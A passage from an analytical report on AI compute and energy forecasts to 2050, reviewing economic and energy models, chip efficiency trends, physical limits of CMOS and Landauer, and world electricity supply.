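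The cut in SemiAnalysis's spending forecast in November 2026 supports this approach. Much of the cut reflected lower prices, but a scenario with fixed prices would have counted all of it as lost compute. A model that calculates growth can also produce an acceleration, which a hand-written slowdown rule excludes.

### Income and prices in an energy model

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a model of energy, land use and emissions in which prices balance supply and demand. They treated AI computing in the United States as an industry like cement or aluminium, which competes with other users for electricity:

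electricity = operations performed × energy per operation

The number of operations depends on income and price. With constant elasticities,

operations = starting level × (income ÷ starting income)^income elasticity × (price ÷ starting price)^price elasticity

In the baseline, the income elasticity is 2.5, the price elasticity is −0.7, and energy per operation never improves. American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of the country's electricity. Their electricity use grows by an average of only 3.5% a year after 2030. The model produces this slowdown without an assumed date or ceiling. If prices are steady and income grows 1.4% a year, an income elasticity of 2.5 produces annual growth of 3.5%.

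Kim and colleagues then varied the elasticities. The table applies the percentage changes from the charts in the workshop version, *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), to the baseline figure. The shares hold other electricity use constant.

| Case | US AI electricity in 2050 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 830 TWh | 10% |
| Income elasticity 1.6 | 365 TWh | 5% |
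| Income elasticity 3.5 | 2,040 TWh | 21% |
| Price elasticity −0.2 or −1.2 | 790–870 TWh | about 10% |

The income results follow almost entirely from the demand equation, and the rest of the energy model, including its power stations and fuel markets, hardly affects them. If income in 2050 is 2.46 times its starting level, raising the elasticity by 1 increases demand by 146%, and lowering it by 0.9 cuts demand by 56%. The charts show exactly these changes.

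Kim and colleagues conclude that AI demand responds weakly to price, so policies acting through prices would have little effect, but their test cannot show this. A change of 0.5 in the price elasticity changes demand by only 5% if the price has changed by about 10%, and with energy per operation fixed, little in the model could change the price by more than that. If the price of computing fell tenfold, an elasticity of −0.2 would raise demand 1.6-fold and one of −1.2 would raise it 16-fold.

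Efficiency improves in two further scenarios. In the Rapid scenario, performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or about 34% a year. In the Slow scenario, it rises by roughly 180% per decade, or about 11% a year. Rapid improvement reduces electricity use so much that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and use it only as a stress test. But leading chips have recently improved by about 40% a year, slightly faster than in the Rapid scenario. The implausible assumption is more likely demand growth, which is far too slow to absorb such gains.

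Kim and colleagues also tried income elasticities of 4, 8 and 10 to find the level at which demand would outgrow efficiency. This takes very high values under Rapid improvement and more moderate ones under Slow improvement. The studies they cite on comparable services support values of 1.6 to 2.0.

The model's compute figures are unusable for a FLOP/s scenario. Its energy coefficient, 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ exajoules per 10²⁴ FLOP, amounts to 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, about a fortieth of the efficiency that AI data centres now deliver. One of the cited sources analyses the Top500 list of supercomputers, which ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, so the coefficient probably describes operations much more precise and energy-intensive than those AI uses. Taken literally, the model's figures imply that American AI in 2050 would deliver 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, an eighth of what the world's AI data centres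 delivered in early 2026. The electricity figures are less affected, because Kim and colleagues doubled the coefficient to match observed consumption.

### Feedback between data centres, chips and the grid

GCAM as extended here leaves out local grid limits and chip supply. In *Feeding the Machine*, Özgün, McConnell and colleagues put both at the centre of a model they built at DNV, a Norwegian advisory and certification company. The model uses system dynamics, a method that tracks how stocks grow and shrink and how each change affects later ones. It runs from 1980 to 2060 and separates AI data centres from general-purpose ones.

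The gap between demand and capacity determines how many data centres the industry wants to build. Supply then limits how many it can build:

share built = the smaller of (available power ÷ power required) and (available chips ÷ chips required)

If the grid can supply 60% of the power and factories 80% of the chips, the industry builds 60% of what it wants. Nine feedback loops connect this limit to prices, profits and technology. Reinforcing loops amplify a change and balancing loops counteract it.

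| Loop | Type | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Grid expansion | reinforcing | demand leads to grid investment, which later makes room for more data centres |
| Pressure build-up | reinforcing | unmet demand adds to orders, so suppliers can fill a smaller share of them |
| Chip production | reinforcing | larger output lowers chip costs and service prices, which raises demand |
| Moore's law | reinforcing | smaller transistors raise profits and demand, which pays for further shrinking |
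| Quality degradation | reinforcing | oversupply cuts margins and quality, so the market shrinks further |
| Capacity adjustment | balancing | new capacity narrows the gap to demand |
| Efficiency gains | balancing | high energy costs push operators towards better chips |
| Economies of scale | balancing | high capital costs push operators towards larger, cheaper sites |
| Price moderation | balancing | low prices enlarge the market until margins recover |

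In the main run, which Özgün and colleagues present for North America, data centres' energy use more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, growing by an average of just over 4% a year. If the world's data centres, which used 485 TWh in 2025, increased their use at the same rate, they would use about 1,300 TWh in 2050, which is within Fan and colleagues' bounds.

The grid does not cause the slowdown in this run, because growth never reaches the model's limit of 15 GW of grid expansion a year. When Özgün and colleagues halved or quartered the available power, AI's energy use fell in proportion from the 2030s, while general-purpose computing was unaffected. However, if the power of the world's AI data centres grows 1.9-fold in 2026, as recent compute growth implies, it will rise by about 27 GW that year. The 15 GW may refer only to North America, but even there growth could soon reach the limit.

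Another test casts doubt on the loops that connect prices to demand. Özgün and colleagues doubled and halved the energy efficiency of chips and found that AI's energy use changed in proportion. If doubling efficiency halves energy use, cheaper computation leads to almost no additional use.

The efficiency trend depends on two exponents. As transistors shrink, a chip's speed rises in proportion to the reduction in size raised to the power n, and its electricity use rises in proportion to the same reduction raised to the power α. Operations per joule therefore rise in proportion to the reduction raised to the power n − α. Özgün and colleagues give a range of 1.7 to 2.0 for n but no value for α. With n at 1.8, halving transistor size raises efficiency 2.3-fold if α is 0.6, but only 1.15-fold if α is 1.6.

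The simulation begins in 1980, but Özgün and colleagues describe no calibration and do not compare its output with the historical record. The starting mix of chips is also out of date. In the model, nearly 80% of new AI data centres now use transistor generations of 14 nanometres or larger, whereas Nvidia's A100 already used a 7-nanometre process in 2020. The move to advanced chips that the model simulates in the late 2020s has therefore largely happened already, so the model may count the resulting efficiency gains twice.

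### An economy that pays for its own automation

Both energy models take income growth as an outside input. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which income depends on AI. Investment buys chips and pays for research. More compute makes it possible to train AI that can perform more tasks and to run more copies of it. Output rises, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

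A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker acting for a representative household, chooses how much of each year's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, ordinary capital, hardware research and software research. The planner picks the split that maximises the value of consumption over time.

Price-performance, which GATE calls hardware efficiency, improves according to

growth rate = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × (orders of magnitude left before the ceiling ÷ orders left at the start)

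Here H is price-performance, R is annual spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant chosen so that growth starts at 27.5% a year. With the default λ of 0.14, a tenfold increase in research spending raises growth from 27.5% to 38% a year. With the default φ of 0.077, each tenfold improvement in hardware reduces the growth rate by 16%, because the easier discoveries come first.

The last term gradually slows growth as hardware approaches its limit, which GATE places five orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. If research kept the underlying rate at 27.5%, price-performance would improve about 970-fold in 25 years without the limit and 180-fold with it. With the limit, growth would have fallen to 15% a year by then, even though nobody had set a date for the slowdown.

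Rapid purchases of chips also become more expensive. With GATE's default settings, buyers pay the normal price multiplied by

[(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

where x is the year's additions as a share of the existing stock. Replacing a worn-out 30% of the stock costs 2.3 times the normal price, doubling the stock costs 10 times and tripling it costs 39 times. These examples ignore retirements in the last two cases.

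Recent data contradict this formula. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while a dollar bought more performance than a year earlier. Nvidia's margins may hide some of the cost of rapid expansion, but nowhere near a factor of 39. The default exponent of 4 is a judgement. *GATE* gives no estimate for chips, but reasons that their supply must be harder to expand than that of ordinary capital, for which it uses an exponent of 2.

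### The $25 trillion result

Despite this heavy penalty on speed, enormous early investment is optimal in GATE. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2025 was about a fiftieth of that.

The argument starts from global wages of about $50 trillion a year. If AI will eventually do all of that work, reaching that point even a year or two sooner is worth trillions of dollars. At first, the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit output. Under GATE's default assumption about how poorly tasks substitute for one another, and if workers stay in their jobs, unlimited AI labour multiplies the total contribution of labour by 1.7 when it covers 30% of tasks and by 35 when it covers 90%. The planner therefore invests early to reach the later stages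 sooner.

Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the model's figure for 2025 investment closer to reality. Lowering the share of research benefits that investors take into account barely changed it. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks reduced it to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or taxes, doubt that robots can do physical work cheaply, or see flaws in the model. They nonetheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

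Other writers at Epoch AI were less persuaded. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* introduces the $25 trillion figure with the word "dubiously". Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts that are more useful for general patterns than for numbers, and warns that some may be errors produced by the optimisation procedure.

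The $25 trillion is weak evidence about future spending, even if the arithmetic is right, because the planner benefits from every gain to the household, whereas a company must recover its costs from customers while competitors copy its discoveries. Under GATE's cost formula and default starting values, raising chip spending from $200 billion to $25 trillion would only about quadruple the compute added that year.

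### Whether AI could speed up the supply of compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is the main quantitative treatment of the argument that AI could accelerate its own hardware supply. An earlier framework, Bio Anchors, had assumed steady exponential progress in hardware and algorithms. Davidson made both respond to research spending and let AI take over part of the research. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe two ways automation can lead back to cheaper compute and better AI. It raises economic output, which attracts investment, and it speeds up hardware research directly.

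Davidson asked how long AI would take to progress from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The central guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much "effective compute" in the largest training run. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Its growth rate is the sum of three others:

growth in effective compute = growth in software efficiency + growth in price-performance + growth in spending on the run

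In the detailed model, crossing the gap takes about 12 years with human researchers and investors alone. Automation shortens this to about 5 years, which raises average growth from 0.33 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. When Davidson drew the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, the median was about 3 years, and a tenth of the runs took more than 12.

None of these figures measures growth in the world's compute, because they include the effects of better algorithms and of the training run's rising share of existing chips.

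Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* puts spending on hardware research at about $100 billion a year, and estimates that AI able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks could add $10 trillion a year to world output. A tenfold increase in research spending is therefore affordable. GATE's equation gives an estimate of what that increase alone might achieve over 15 years, with the ceiling left out and spending held constant after the increase.

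| Value of λ | Initial growth in price-performance with ten times the research | Gain after 15 years, relative to no increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625, the low end of GATE's range | 32% a year | 1.6-fold |
| 0.14, GATE's default | 38% a year | 3-fold |
| 0.4, *GATE*'s estimate for research labour | 69% a year | 57-fold |

The last two rows differ because research labour grows more slowly than research spending. *GATE* assumes that spending 1% more on research adds only about 0.35% more research labour, so it multiplies 0.4 by 0.35. If AI systems could replace human engineers, the supply of research labour could grow much faster than that, and the 0.4 would become more relevant. Davidson's argument centres on this possibility. The table's 57-fold gain requires AI to replace researchers in every part of the work, including experiments that use expensive equipment, so it is closer to a high-end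 case than an expected one.

### Software, chip design and factories

Faster software research would not by itself add any FLOP/s. In GATE, software efficiency initially grows 70% a year, compounded continuously, so effective compute would double in a year even if the stock of chips stayed the same. The economist Ben Golub, in *GATE review*, praises the model for separating software progress, which benefits every existing chip, from hardware progress, which benefits only new ones. Potlogea and Ho note that some researchers expect AI to improve its own software rapidly without more physical compute. This could greatly change what AI can do without changing a scenario's compute total.

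Better chip designs raise compute only after factories have made the chips and data centres have power for them. Epoch AI objects that GATE does not explicitly model these delays. *GATE* cites the 1.6 to 2.2 years that a chip factory takes from construction to production, but uses them to set the cost of rapid growth, so a planner in the model can skip the wait by paying enough. Davidson's framework also leaves out delays between developing AI and deploying it.

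AI might also shorten the delays. The same Epoch AI article mentions robots that speed up construction and AI systems that improve project designs, though it calls these possibilities very speculative. The objection is strongest against a sudden surge. If AI began to automate chip design in 2030, factory delays of two to five years would prevent most of the extra compute from arriving by 2032, but would leave at least 15 years for it to accumulate before 2050.

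### The evidence for the elasticities

A calculated slowdown is only as reliable as the responses it assumes, and the estimates of these come from settings far removed from AI data centres. Kim and colleagues base their price elasticities on studies of internet services and Bitcoin adoption. *GATE* takes its figure for research labour, 0.4, from work on Stockfish, a chess program, and applies it to chip design. Its assumption that 30% of compute is lost each year is based on failures in a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* acknowledges "very limited empirical evidence" for many of its key parameters.

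The price elasticity determines whether greater efficiency raises or lowers demand for compute. Suppose better software halves both the operations needed for a task and the task's price. If the elasticity is −0.7, people request 1.6 times as many tasks, and total operations fall by 19%. If it is −1.2, they request 2.3 times as many, and total operations rise by 15%. The effect changes direction at −1, which is within the range Kim and colleagues tested. The same reasoning applies to electricity when chips need less energy per operation, to the extent that energy savings lower the price.

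Market data cannot yet settle the question. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar roughly doubled and the compute bought each year rose more than tenfold. If lower prices explained all of this growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about −3.3, far outside the tested range. But AI also became much more useful, so buyers would have wanted more chips even if prices had not fallen. Estimating the elasticity would require cases in which prices changed for reasons unrelated to demand, such as an unexpected factory delay or a new tariff.

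The income elasticity has a similar problem. It would have to be about 46 for 2% income growth alone to reproduce the present 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales. An elasticity of 2.5 may suit a mature industry, but it doesn't determine when AI will become one. The modeller must still choose when the boom changes to ordinary growth, and in GCAM that choice is built into the elasticity from the start.

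These models are therefore better for testing a scenario than for estimating its compute total. They can show whether an assumed path requires more investment than the economy could provide, or requires demand to grow even as prices rise. To estimate total compute in 2050, a modeller would have to run them with many sets of elasticities and report the full range of results, because no single set has enough evidence to serve as a central case.

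## How far energy efficiency can still improve

The assumed path for energy efficiency can matter more than the electricity forecast, and the views described so far differ on it. Kim and colleagues used gains of 34% a year only as a stress test, while Epoch AI estimates gains of 40% a year for leading AI chips.

### Measured trends

Estimates of past improvement range from 26% to 55% a year, mainly because researchers measured different machines.

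| Machines | Period | Improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | 1950–2000 | 55% |
| Computers in general | since 2000 | 30% |
| 47 GPUs used for machine learning | 2010–2023 | 26% |
| Nine widely used AI chips | since the late 2010s | 40% |
| Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU of each year, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 55% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 34% |

The first four figures appear in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity industry's research institute produced with Epoch AI. The 40% estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 30% to 60%, because it is based on few chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the corresponding doubling time as two years. A newer Epoch AI overview also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29%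 a year.

The figure for Nvidia's fastest GPUs comes from Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* For whole supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues attribute nearly all the improvement to newer chips, with better cooling and power supply adding less than 5% a year. Reducing server overhead could help a little more, but EPRI calculates that eliminating it entirely would at most double efficiency, equivalent to two or three years of progress in chips.

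The energy efficiency of the latest Nvidia chips has improved by less than 40% a year. According to EPRI, the B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, a gain of 27% a year. Its successor, the B300, has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but draws 1,100 watts instead of 1,000, so it performs about 9% fewer 8-bit operations per joule. The B300 is more efficient only at 4 bits, by a factor of about 1.4.

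In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) concludes that Nvidia's Rubin generation, which entered volume production in 2026, is no more efficient per chip than Blackwell. This is probably too pessimistic, because Sharma's speed figures for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rise fivefold from 16 to 8 bits, whereas speed normally doubles when the number of bits is halved. If speed doubles at each step as usual, Rubin performs roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the B200, a gain of about 18–25% a year.

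Other designers report faster progress. Google's TPU v6e is 67% more efficient than the v5e, which came out about a year earlier. AMD projects 20 times more compute per watt in 2030 than in 2024, according to DataCenterNews. That would be 65% a year, but AMD has yet to build the products. For the industry as a whole, 30% a year seems a safer starting point than 40%.

### Where the gains came from

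Nvidia has advertised a much steeper trend, a 1,000-fold increase in AI speed between the P100 of 2016 and the B200 of 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit operations on the old chip with sparse 4-bit operations on the new one. The increase can be split roughly as follows:

| Contribution | Factor |
|---|---|
| Sparse rating | 2 |
| Numbers of 4 bits instead of 16 | 4 |
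| Power per chip, from about 300 to 1,000 watts | 3.3 |
| Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices | about 5 |
| Smaller transistors, better layout and everything else | about 8 |

The factor for Tensor Cores is an inference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit support and Tensor Cores together raised speed about tenfold, and Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives the same figure. Halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about five for Tensor Cores.

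The last row is the best guide to future improvement, because the other contributions are hard to repeat or do not save energy. An eightfold improvement in eight years is 30% a year, the same rate as for computers in general since 2000. Outsiders cannot break this remainder down precisely, because chip companies don't publish the necessary design details.

Packaging mainly affects the energy that chips use to move data, which peak ratings leave out. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules for reading one bit from external memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations, so a chip has to use each number many times to be efficient. Placing memory beside the processor shortens the wires, which reduces the energy needed for each read.

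Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. In Nvidia's fastest GPUs, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth has risen 30% a year, which may make it harder for chips to reach their peak efficiency in real work. Rubin partly reverses this trend because it has nearly three times the B200's bandwidth, and its efficiency in real work may improve more than its peak efficiency.

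More specialised chips could still improve energy efficiency somewhat. Meta's MTIA chip performs 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, against 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need. Designers can remove some of that overhead, but a usable chip also needs circuits to control the computation and move data.

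### Why number formats cannot keep shrinking

Epoch AI explains that number formats with fewer bits save energy because they need smaller circuits, so more operations fit on the same chip area. But they can represent fewer values. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, a 4-bit format 16, and a 1-bit format two. Designers can halve a 4-bit format only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each halving doubled speed, as it usually has, the total gain would be fourfold, or about four years of improvement at 40% a year.

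Even that gain may not be achievable. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that narrower formats make results less accurate and that converting numbers into them takes extra work. If developers used larger models to compensate for the lower accuracy, they would lose part of the saving.

Treating a one-time change of number format as a permanent trend causes a large error in long-run projections. EPRI assumes that chip efficiency improves 33% a year and that a one-time move from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles efficiency over five years, which raises growth to 52% a year for that period. Extending the 52% rate for another 19 years, instead of returning to 33%, would make projected efficiency in 2050 almost 13 times too high.

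### The limit of present chip technology

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, in which transistors switch as electric charge flows in and out of them. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could become by adding the two main energy costs of an operation, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

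They assume that each switch charges one wire, and they consider 4-bit operations at about room temperature.

| Input | Range for a chip near the limit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Q, heat per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | less would make switching unreliable |
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and a tenth of them switch |
| C, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | today's wires are at the top of the range |
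| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | wires shorten as transistors shrink |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | today's chips use about 0.7 V, and very low voltages cause errors and leakage |

When every input is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so improving transistors alone would leave about half of the energy use. Ho and colleagues drew the inputs at random and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction.

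To compare this with the H100, they assume that the energy of an ideal operation rises with the square of the number of bits. On that assumption, the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. EPRI gives the range as 50 to 1,000 times.

The figure of 200 depends on the chip and number format. In the calculation by Ho and colleagues, halving the number of bits cuts the energy per operation fourfold, but real chips have gained only about twofold. The gap between a B200 and the limit therefore doubles with each halving, from about 130-fold at 16 bits to 260-fold at 8 bits and 520-fold at 4 bits. For a model that counts 8-bit operations on a B200, 200 is too low.

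The semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, projects far smaller gains from the physical components. It projects that transistor spacing will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and voltage will fall to 0.6 volts, with no change in capacitance per metre. Under the formula above, these changes would make wiring only 1.7 times as efficient in 15 years. Efficiency growth of 40% a year over the same period would be a more than 150-fold improvement. Most of that would have to come from using fewer switches per operation, through narrower number formats and simpler circuits, and those gains are limited too.

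### The Landauer limit

Thermodynamics sets a more fundamental limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, or 27 °C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is close to k_B × T without the logarithm, but the difference is small compared with their other uncertainties.

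At the Landauer limit, one joule can erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Sharma warns against comparing that number directly with FLOP per joule, because one operation involves many bits. If a 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches and each switch erases one bit, the limit is between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 25 to 2,500 times the central CMOS estimate. Practical chips cannot get very close to the limit, because thermal noise would flip bits held by so little energy.

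The Landauer limit falls in proportion to a chip's temperature, but refrigerating the chip would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

### How chips could pass these limits

Each limit holds only under certain assumptions, and the CMOS limit has more of them.

| Assumption | Technology that would break it | Limit it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chips represent numbers digitally | analogue circuits, which use continuous quantities | CMOS |
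| Electric charge stores and carries information | optical connections or electron spin | CMOS |
| Memory is separate from the processor | computing inside the memory | CMOS |
| Chips contain no engineered nanomaterials | carbon-nanotube wiring | CMOS |
| Switching turns stored energy into heat | adiabatic circuits, which recover much of it | CMOS |
| Computation erases information | reversible computing | CMOS and Landauer |

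Reversible computing avoids erasing bits by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and produces one, so its inputs can't always be recovered from its output. A reversible gate produces extra bits so that its inputs can always be recovered. After copying out the result, the computer can run the steps in reverse, which returns the extra bits to their starting values without erasing them.

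The circuit also has to recover the energy of its signals, which it can do by charging and discharging its wires gradually. Slower switching saves more energy but requires more chips to do the same work in the same time. These circuits need a substantial redesign, and Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate. A scenario that relies on them should include a start date for mass production and the cost of the slower chips.

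### How soon the limits would matter

The number of years needed for a given gain is

years = ln(gain) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, a 16-fold gain takes 8.2 years (ln 16 ÷ ln 1.4 = 2.77 ÷ 0.336). The table starts in early 2026. Its last column treats the CMOS estimate as lognormal, measured from the H100 at 16-bit precision.

| Gain | Years at 1.4 | Year reached at 1.4 | Year reached at 1.3 | Chance that CMOS allows it |
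|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 8.2 | 2034 | 2036 | about 95% |
| 64-fold | 12.4 | 2038 | 2041 | about 75% |
| 200-fold | 15.7 | 2041 | 2046 | about 50% |
| 512-fold | 18.5 | 2044 | 2049 | about 30% |

If energy efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, it will reach all four gains before 2050. Over the 24 years to 2050, that rate would multiply efficiency by about 3,200, and the chance that CMOS allows this much is only about 5%. Extrapolating the rate to 2050 therefore assumes a new kind of chip, even if the modeller never mentions one.

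Growth in efficiency would probably slow before reaching a ceiling. In *GATE*'s equation for hardware, growth declines in proportion to the orders of magnitude left before the ceiling. If efficiency follows the same rule and initially grows 1.4-fold a year, it rises about 63-fold by 2050 with a ceiling of 200 times its starting level. Ceilings of 50 and 1,000 times give about 30-fold and 117-fold, so a twentyfold difference in the ceiling changes the result only about fourfold. Under this rule, a modeller can make a useful estimate for 2050 without knowing the ceiling precisely.

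### Price-performance and energy efficiency

Some modellers use price-performance as a stand-in for energy efficiency. The ratio between the two is the power that a dollar's worth of chips draws:

(FLOP/s per dollar) ÷ (FLOP per joule) = watts per dollar

Price-performance and energy efficiency improve at the same rate only if watts per dollar stay constant. Epoch AI finds that watts per dollar have stayed roughly flat for AI chips, but they have fallen for the fastest Nvidia GPUs. From 2007 to 2025, the nominal prices of these GPUs rose 22.7% a year and their power only 8.6%, so performance per watt grew faster (about 55% a year) than performance per dollar (about 37%).

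Before 2023, performance per watt grew faster than performance per dollar. Since then the order may have reversed, with performance per dollar growing 49% a year and performance per watt 40%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI finds that almost all of the gain in performance per dollar came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

Profit margins are one reason for such differences. If Nvidia halved its prices, price-performance would double and energy efficiency would stay the same. Operators can also trade price-performance for energy efficiency by running chips at a lower voltage and speed, which uses less energy per operation but gets less computation from each dollar of hardware.

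Using the wrong measure can badly distort a long projection. If a modeller fixes the power supply but applies 49% a year instead of 40%, they overstate compute after 24 years by a factor of 4.5. If they fix spending and apply the 55% from Nvidia's fastest GPUs instead of the 37%, they overstate it about 20-fold.

The same mistake can hide how much power a scenario needs. Shiller's most optimistic scenario raises price-performance 512-fold. If energy efficiency also rose 512-fold, computing at the rebuilt total of 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s would draw about 7 terawatts, twice the world's present average electricity generation. If efficiency gains stopped at 200-fold, it would draw 18 terawatts.

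Chips can keep getting cheaper after energy efficiency stops improving, but buyers benefit less and less. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000. If equally fast hardware cost 100 times less but used as much power, the combined cost would fall only tenfold, from $33,000 to $3,300, and electricity would account for more than 90% of it.

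## How much power there could be and how much capacity is used

Once chips stop becoming more efficient, total computing can grow only if data centres get more electricity or use more of their chips' capacity. AI cannot use more electricity than the world generates, and a chip cannot exceed its rated speed.

### World electricity supply

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), which forecasts 3.6% growth for 2026. Consumption in 2026 would then be about 29,600 TWh, an average of 3.4 terawatts (TW). Power stations generate slightly more, because grids lose some electricity on the way to users. AI data centres with a capacity of 30 GW and a load factor of 70% account for about 0.6% of this consumption.

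Electricity supply grows much more slowly than AI has grown. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects growth of 3.6% a year until 2030, or about 1,100 TWh a year. For 2050, Fan and colleagues cite 50,000 TWh from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which Evans explains includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* reports that the IEA expects electricity use to nearly double by 2050.

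| Projection for 2050 | Electricity (TWh) | Average power (TW) |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, Economic Transition Scenario | 44,500 | 5.1 |
| IEA, Stated Policies Scenario | 50,000 | 5.7 |
| Twice the use of 2025 | 57,200 | 6.5 |
| Growth of 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2050 | 69,000 | 7.9 |

These figures describe what people will probably buy, not physical limits. AI companies could push the total higher by paying for more power stations. Power Magazine's *The Age of Electricity and 5 Other Forces* reports that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on generation and $400 billion on grids. Dividing the combined $1.4 trillion by yearly growth of 1,100 TWh gives roughly $11,000 per kilowatt of additional average supply, though some of the money replaces old equipment.

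Building power supply fast enough is harder. In 2024 manufacturers could have made more than twice as many solar panels as the world installed, but grid spending has grown less than half as fast as spending on generation since 2015. Data centres can avoid the grid by burning gas on site. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation by 2030, which is no more than the demand AI data centres probably add in 2026 alone. A site that relies on its own gas plant also needs generating capacity 30–70% above its demand, and gas turbines are scarce.

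### AI's possible share and its cost

Data centres already use around 20% of electricity in Ireland and 25% in Virginia, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. These places host computing for customers elsewhere, so they are a poor guide to what share the whole world would accept. BloombergNEF projects that all data centres will use a tenth of world electricity in 2050, which is high compared with official forecasts. Assuming a tenth for AI alone is therefore generous but not absurd.

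AI companies could afford that much electricity. Shiller calculates that 1% of world electricity output would cost less than $100 billion a year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour; 300 TWh would cost $60 billion. In an S&P Global example with electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour and 75% uptime, each kilowatt of capacity costs about $44 a month to power, or $530 a year. The company renting the space invests about $30,000 per kilowatt, or $6,000 a year if its equipment lasts five years. Doubling the price of electricity would then raise the combined annual cost by only 8%.

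AI companies can thus outbid most other users of electricity and afford a large share of the supply, but taking that share would be politically difficult. The IEA reports growing local opposition to data centres, and Industrial Info Resources mentions efforts in the United States to halt, pause or ban their construction.

At present prices, equipping 1 TW of data centres would cost $30 trillion, while their electricity would cost about $530 billion a year. The cost of hardware would therefore limit growth long before the cost of electricity did. That could change if hardware became much cheaper per watt, since each dollar of hardware would then use more power.

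### Shiller's totals in terawatts

Shiller lists Nvidia's B100 with a 16-bit speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a power draw of 700 watts, which is 5 × 10¹² FLOP/J. At that efficiency, the Moderate scenario's published total for 2050 needs

3.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10¹² FLOP/J = 6.5 TW.

If efficiency improved 16-fold, as price-performance does in this scenario, the chips would need 0.4 TW.

Both results are too low, because the B100 rating is for sparse operations while Shiller's totals use dense speeds, and because 700 watts covers only the chip. For comparison, Pilz and colleagues report that xAI's Colossus performed 2.0 × 10²⁰ dense 16-bit FLOP/s on 300 megawatts in March 2025, or 0.67 × 10¹² FLOP/J. Shiller's rating for the H100, the main chip in Colossus, implies 2.9 × 10¹² FLOP/J, 4.3 times as much. The sparse rating accounts for a factor of two, and the power used by the rest of the facility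 accounts for a factor of slightly more than two.

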